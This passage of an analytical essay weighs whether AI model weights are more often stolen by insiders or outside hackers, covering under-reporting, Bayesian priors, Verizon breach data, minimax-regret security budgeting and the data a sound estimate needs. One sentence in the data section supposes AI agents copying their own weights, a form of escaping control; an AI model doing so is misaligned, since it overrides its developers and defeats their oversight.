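*Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes a better version of the method, which requires two lists to be independent only among cases with the same measured characteristics. For thefts, these might be the type of thief and the size of the company. But researchers would need many cases of each type, and they have only three leaks. They would also have to recognise when two lists describe the same theft, which is impossible for a case like the unnamed data-centre attack that Gladstone AI reported.

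### Starting from a reasonable prior

A Bayesian statistician could object that we don't need to know the visibilities exactly, because we can start with reasonable beliefs about them, called a prior, and update those as evidence comes in. Bradshaw and Blei did this for US colleges. They based their priors on the National Crime Victimization Survey, which has asked Americans for 50 years about crimes against them, including those they never reported. This let them estimate that reporting rates for the college population as a whole had probably risen.

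No such survey exists for weight theft, so someone might try a neutral prior that treats every visibility from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Bradshaw and Blei cite earlier work showing that such priors can give an infinite expected total. Under one standard version, the public count does not change beliefs about visibility. The expected number of thefts is then the average of *K* ÷ *v* over that range, and values of *v* close to zero make that average infinite.

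The infinity disappears if we keep to the earlier ranges, 0.1 to 0.8 for insiders and 0.02 to 0.5 for intrusions. But there is more than one way to spread belief evenly across a range. The table shows three, each applied to the same record of eight insider cases and two intrusions:

| What the prior spreads evenly | Probability that intrusions outnumber insider thefts |
|---|---|
| Visibility | 19% |
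| The logarithm of visibility | 39% |
| The number of thefts behind each public case (1 ÷ *v*) | 57% |

These figures leave out chance variation in the counts and treat the two visibilities as unrelated. Which route probably leads depends on which of the three priors is used, even though all three sound neutral. The 57% comes from a prior that gives much more weight to low visibilities, with intrusion visibility as likely to be below 0.04 as above it.

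An informed prior would be better. An intelligence officer who knew of 30 undisclosed intrusions and one undisclosed insider theft would have good reason to think that intrusions are less likely to become public than insider thefts. But the rest of us can't check what the officer knows, and a prior based on published expert opinion would partly count the public cases twice, because experts rely on them too.

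*A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018), which estimates unreported tuberculosis cases, tests how much its results change with the prior. Anyone who ranks insiders and hackers by estimating unreported thefts should publish the same test, because a ranking that holds under only one person's prior reflects that person's beliefs more than the thefts themselves.

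### Borrowing evidence from other industries

Other industries have much longer records of theft. Verizon found that outsiders were involved in 88% of breaches and insiders in 12%. Many of the insider cases were mistakes, such as sending a file to the wrong person. Staff deliberately misused their access in just under 4% of breaches, and in 60% of those the motive was convenience, such as emailing work home.

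These counts are much stronger evidence than a handful of leaks. Outsiders were involved in about 19,700 breaches and deliberate misuse in 766, a ratio of about 26 to 1. Deliberate misuse could be more common only if outside breaches were more than 26 times as likely to become public. That would require something like a 90% chance of passing each of the four steps from detection to disclosure for outside breaches, compared with 40% for misuse. For data breaches in general, it is reasonable to bet that outsiders commit more than insiders do.

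Weight theft is a narrower question than breaches in general. Ransomware played a part in 48% of the breaches Verizon counted, and ransomware attackers announce themselves. A closer comparison is between state-linked hackers and staff who misused their access for reasons other than convenience. Verizon's percentages imply roughly 2,500 breaches by these hackers and 300 by these staff, or about eight to one. A difference in visibility could more easily explain that gap. Two equally common kinds of breach would produce it if the hackers' breaches had an 84% chance of passing each step toward being counted and the insiders' had a 50% chance.

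Insiders are also likely to be less visible in this dataset because many of the organisations that supply it are security companies that look for hackers. Misuse fell from nearly 8% of breaches in the 2024 edition to just under 4% in 2026, and Verizon attributes some of the change to which organisations contributed and how well they could detect malicious insiders.

The answer also depends on the industry. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR, 2026) puts the outside share at 95% in manufacturing but 78% in education, and cautions that reporting rules may explain part of such differences. It isn't clear which industry AI developers most resemble. They guard valuable designs, as manufacturers do, but many of their staff are researchers used to sharing their work.

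The relative shares of insiders and hackers depend largely on which other kind of record is used for comparison. Employees and business partners account for most of the US trade-secret cases, while hacking makes up nearly half of the CSIS list.

None of these records is about the theft of anything quite like weights. ITIF describes the case of Xiaorong You, a Coca-Cola engineer who got around the company's security by photographing secret formulas for food-packaging coatings on her computer screen. A phone camera, like Linwei Ding's notes app, is no use for copying weights, so trade-secret cases probably make it look easier for an insider to take weights than it is. Breach statistics may have the same problem with hackers, because many breaches involve customer records or passwords on internet-connected systems, and a careful developer would keep its weights harder to reach.

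### Acting without a ranking

Governments and companies have to spend their security budgets before anyone settles the question. Manski recommends a rule for such decisions called minimax regret. Regret is the gap between what a choice achieves and what the best option would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose a government expects future thefts to fall within the earlier ranges, 10 to 80 by insiders and 4 to 100 by outsiders. Suppose also that spending its whole budget on vetting and monitoring staff would halve insider thefts, spending it all on network defences would halve outsider thefts, and splitting it would reduce each type in proportion to its share of the budget.

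| Choice | Worst case | Thefts prevented | Most it could have prevented | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on staff | 10 insider thefts, 100 intrusions | 5 | 50 | 45 |
| All on networks | 80 insider thefts, 4 intrusions | 2 | 40 | 38 |
| Half on each | 10 insider thefts, 100 intrusions | 27.5 | 50 | 22.5 |

The best division under this rule is about 46% on staff and 54% on networks, with a maximum regret of 20.6. The exact percentages mean little because the example assumes that every theft does equal harm and that both kinds of defence work equally well. But the government can reach a defensible decision without deciding whether insiders or hackers steal more.

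### The data a sound inference needs

Researchers would first have to agree, before seeing any cases, how to classify them. Verizon shows that this is practical by converting anonymised cases from almost a hundred organisations to one scheme, VERIS. Some of that scheme's classifications would matter here, such as treating former employees as external, whereas the UK's 2023 definition counts them as insiders. A scheme for weight theft would also need a category for mixed cases, and rules for planted employees and for AI agents that copy their own weights.

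A count would also have to show how many cases have no known route. Verizon leaves unknown values out of its percentages. Its breakdown of insiders by job covers 1,000 of the roughly 2,700 breaches that involved insiders. Leaving out the unknowns is harmless if they resemble the known cases, but whether they do is one of the things we want to find out about weight theft.

Investigators should also say how sure they are of the route, because a single label hides any doubt from people who use the data later. Operation Aurora appears on lists of hacking campaigns, but ITIF notes a Reuters report from early 2010 that Google was looking into whether staff at its office in China had helped. A dataset could record such a case as, say, 80% likely to be an outside intrusion and 20% likely to be mixed, and update the figures as evidence came in.

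Counts of attempts would provide a separate check if researchers also knew how often attempts succeed. Companies occasionally publish such counts. Verizon reports that Amazon said it had stopped more than 1,800 attempts by North Korean remote workers to get into the company. To estimate a success rate, we would also need to know how many attempts Amazon failed to stop.

Staged thefts can measure how often a company detects each route, but visibility also depends on what happens after detection. To measure visibility fully, researchers would need a set of real thefts that they had found without relying on disclosure. Auditors might, for instance, search every record of access to the weights at a few companies and then check which of the thefts they found had become public. They would need many thefts, because if four out of ten had become public, the 95% confidence interval for visibility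 would run from about 12% to 74%.

Compulsory confidential reports to a single body would remove much of the difference in companies' willingness to disclose. Existing reporting laws don't achieve this because they cover different incidents and send reports to different places. A better system would require every developer to report each known theft and its route, and to file a report even when it had found none. The body could then publish yearly totals for each route without naming anyone.

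The college figures show the limits of compulsory reporting. In Bradshaw and Blei's data, 42% of the annual records show no reported assaults, including some from colleges with as many as 36,000 students. A zero may mean that nothing happened or that nobody came forward. Researchers can at least survey people about crimes they didn't report, but a company may not know that someone has copied its weights. It would then truthfully report zero thefts and give the same answer in a survey.

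Comparing the risks also requires knowing how much harm each theft does. If there were 20 insider thefts and 40 intrusions, but the average insider theft did three times as much harm, insiders would cause 60% of the total harm. This difference may explain why two accounts of Chinese espionage seem to disagree. Darren Tromblay, who wrote the ITIF report, calls insider threats the "most damaging vector", while CSIS calls hacking China's preferred mode of espionage. Both could be right if hackers steal more often but insiders do more damage. To estimate the harm from stolen weights, researchers would need to find out whether the thief ran the model, sold it, published it or never managed to use it.

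Finally, someone would have to check that past cases resemble future ones. Verizon acknowledges that its latest data end before the growth in AI-assisted attacks it saw in early 2026. One way to test a method is to hide some of the data, predict them from the rest and compare the predictions with the hidden data. Bradshaw and Blei did this with reported assaults, because nobody knew the true totals. A method can pass that test and still be badly wrong about hidden cases. One that assumes 40% of thefts become public, when the real figure is 4%, could predict next year's public cases perfectly and still leave nine out of every ten thefts out of its estimated total.
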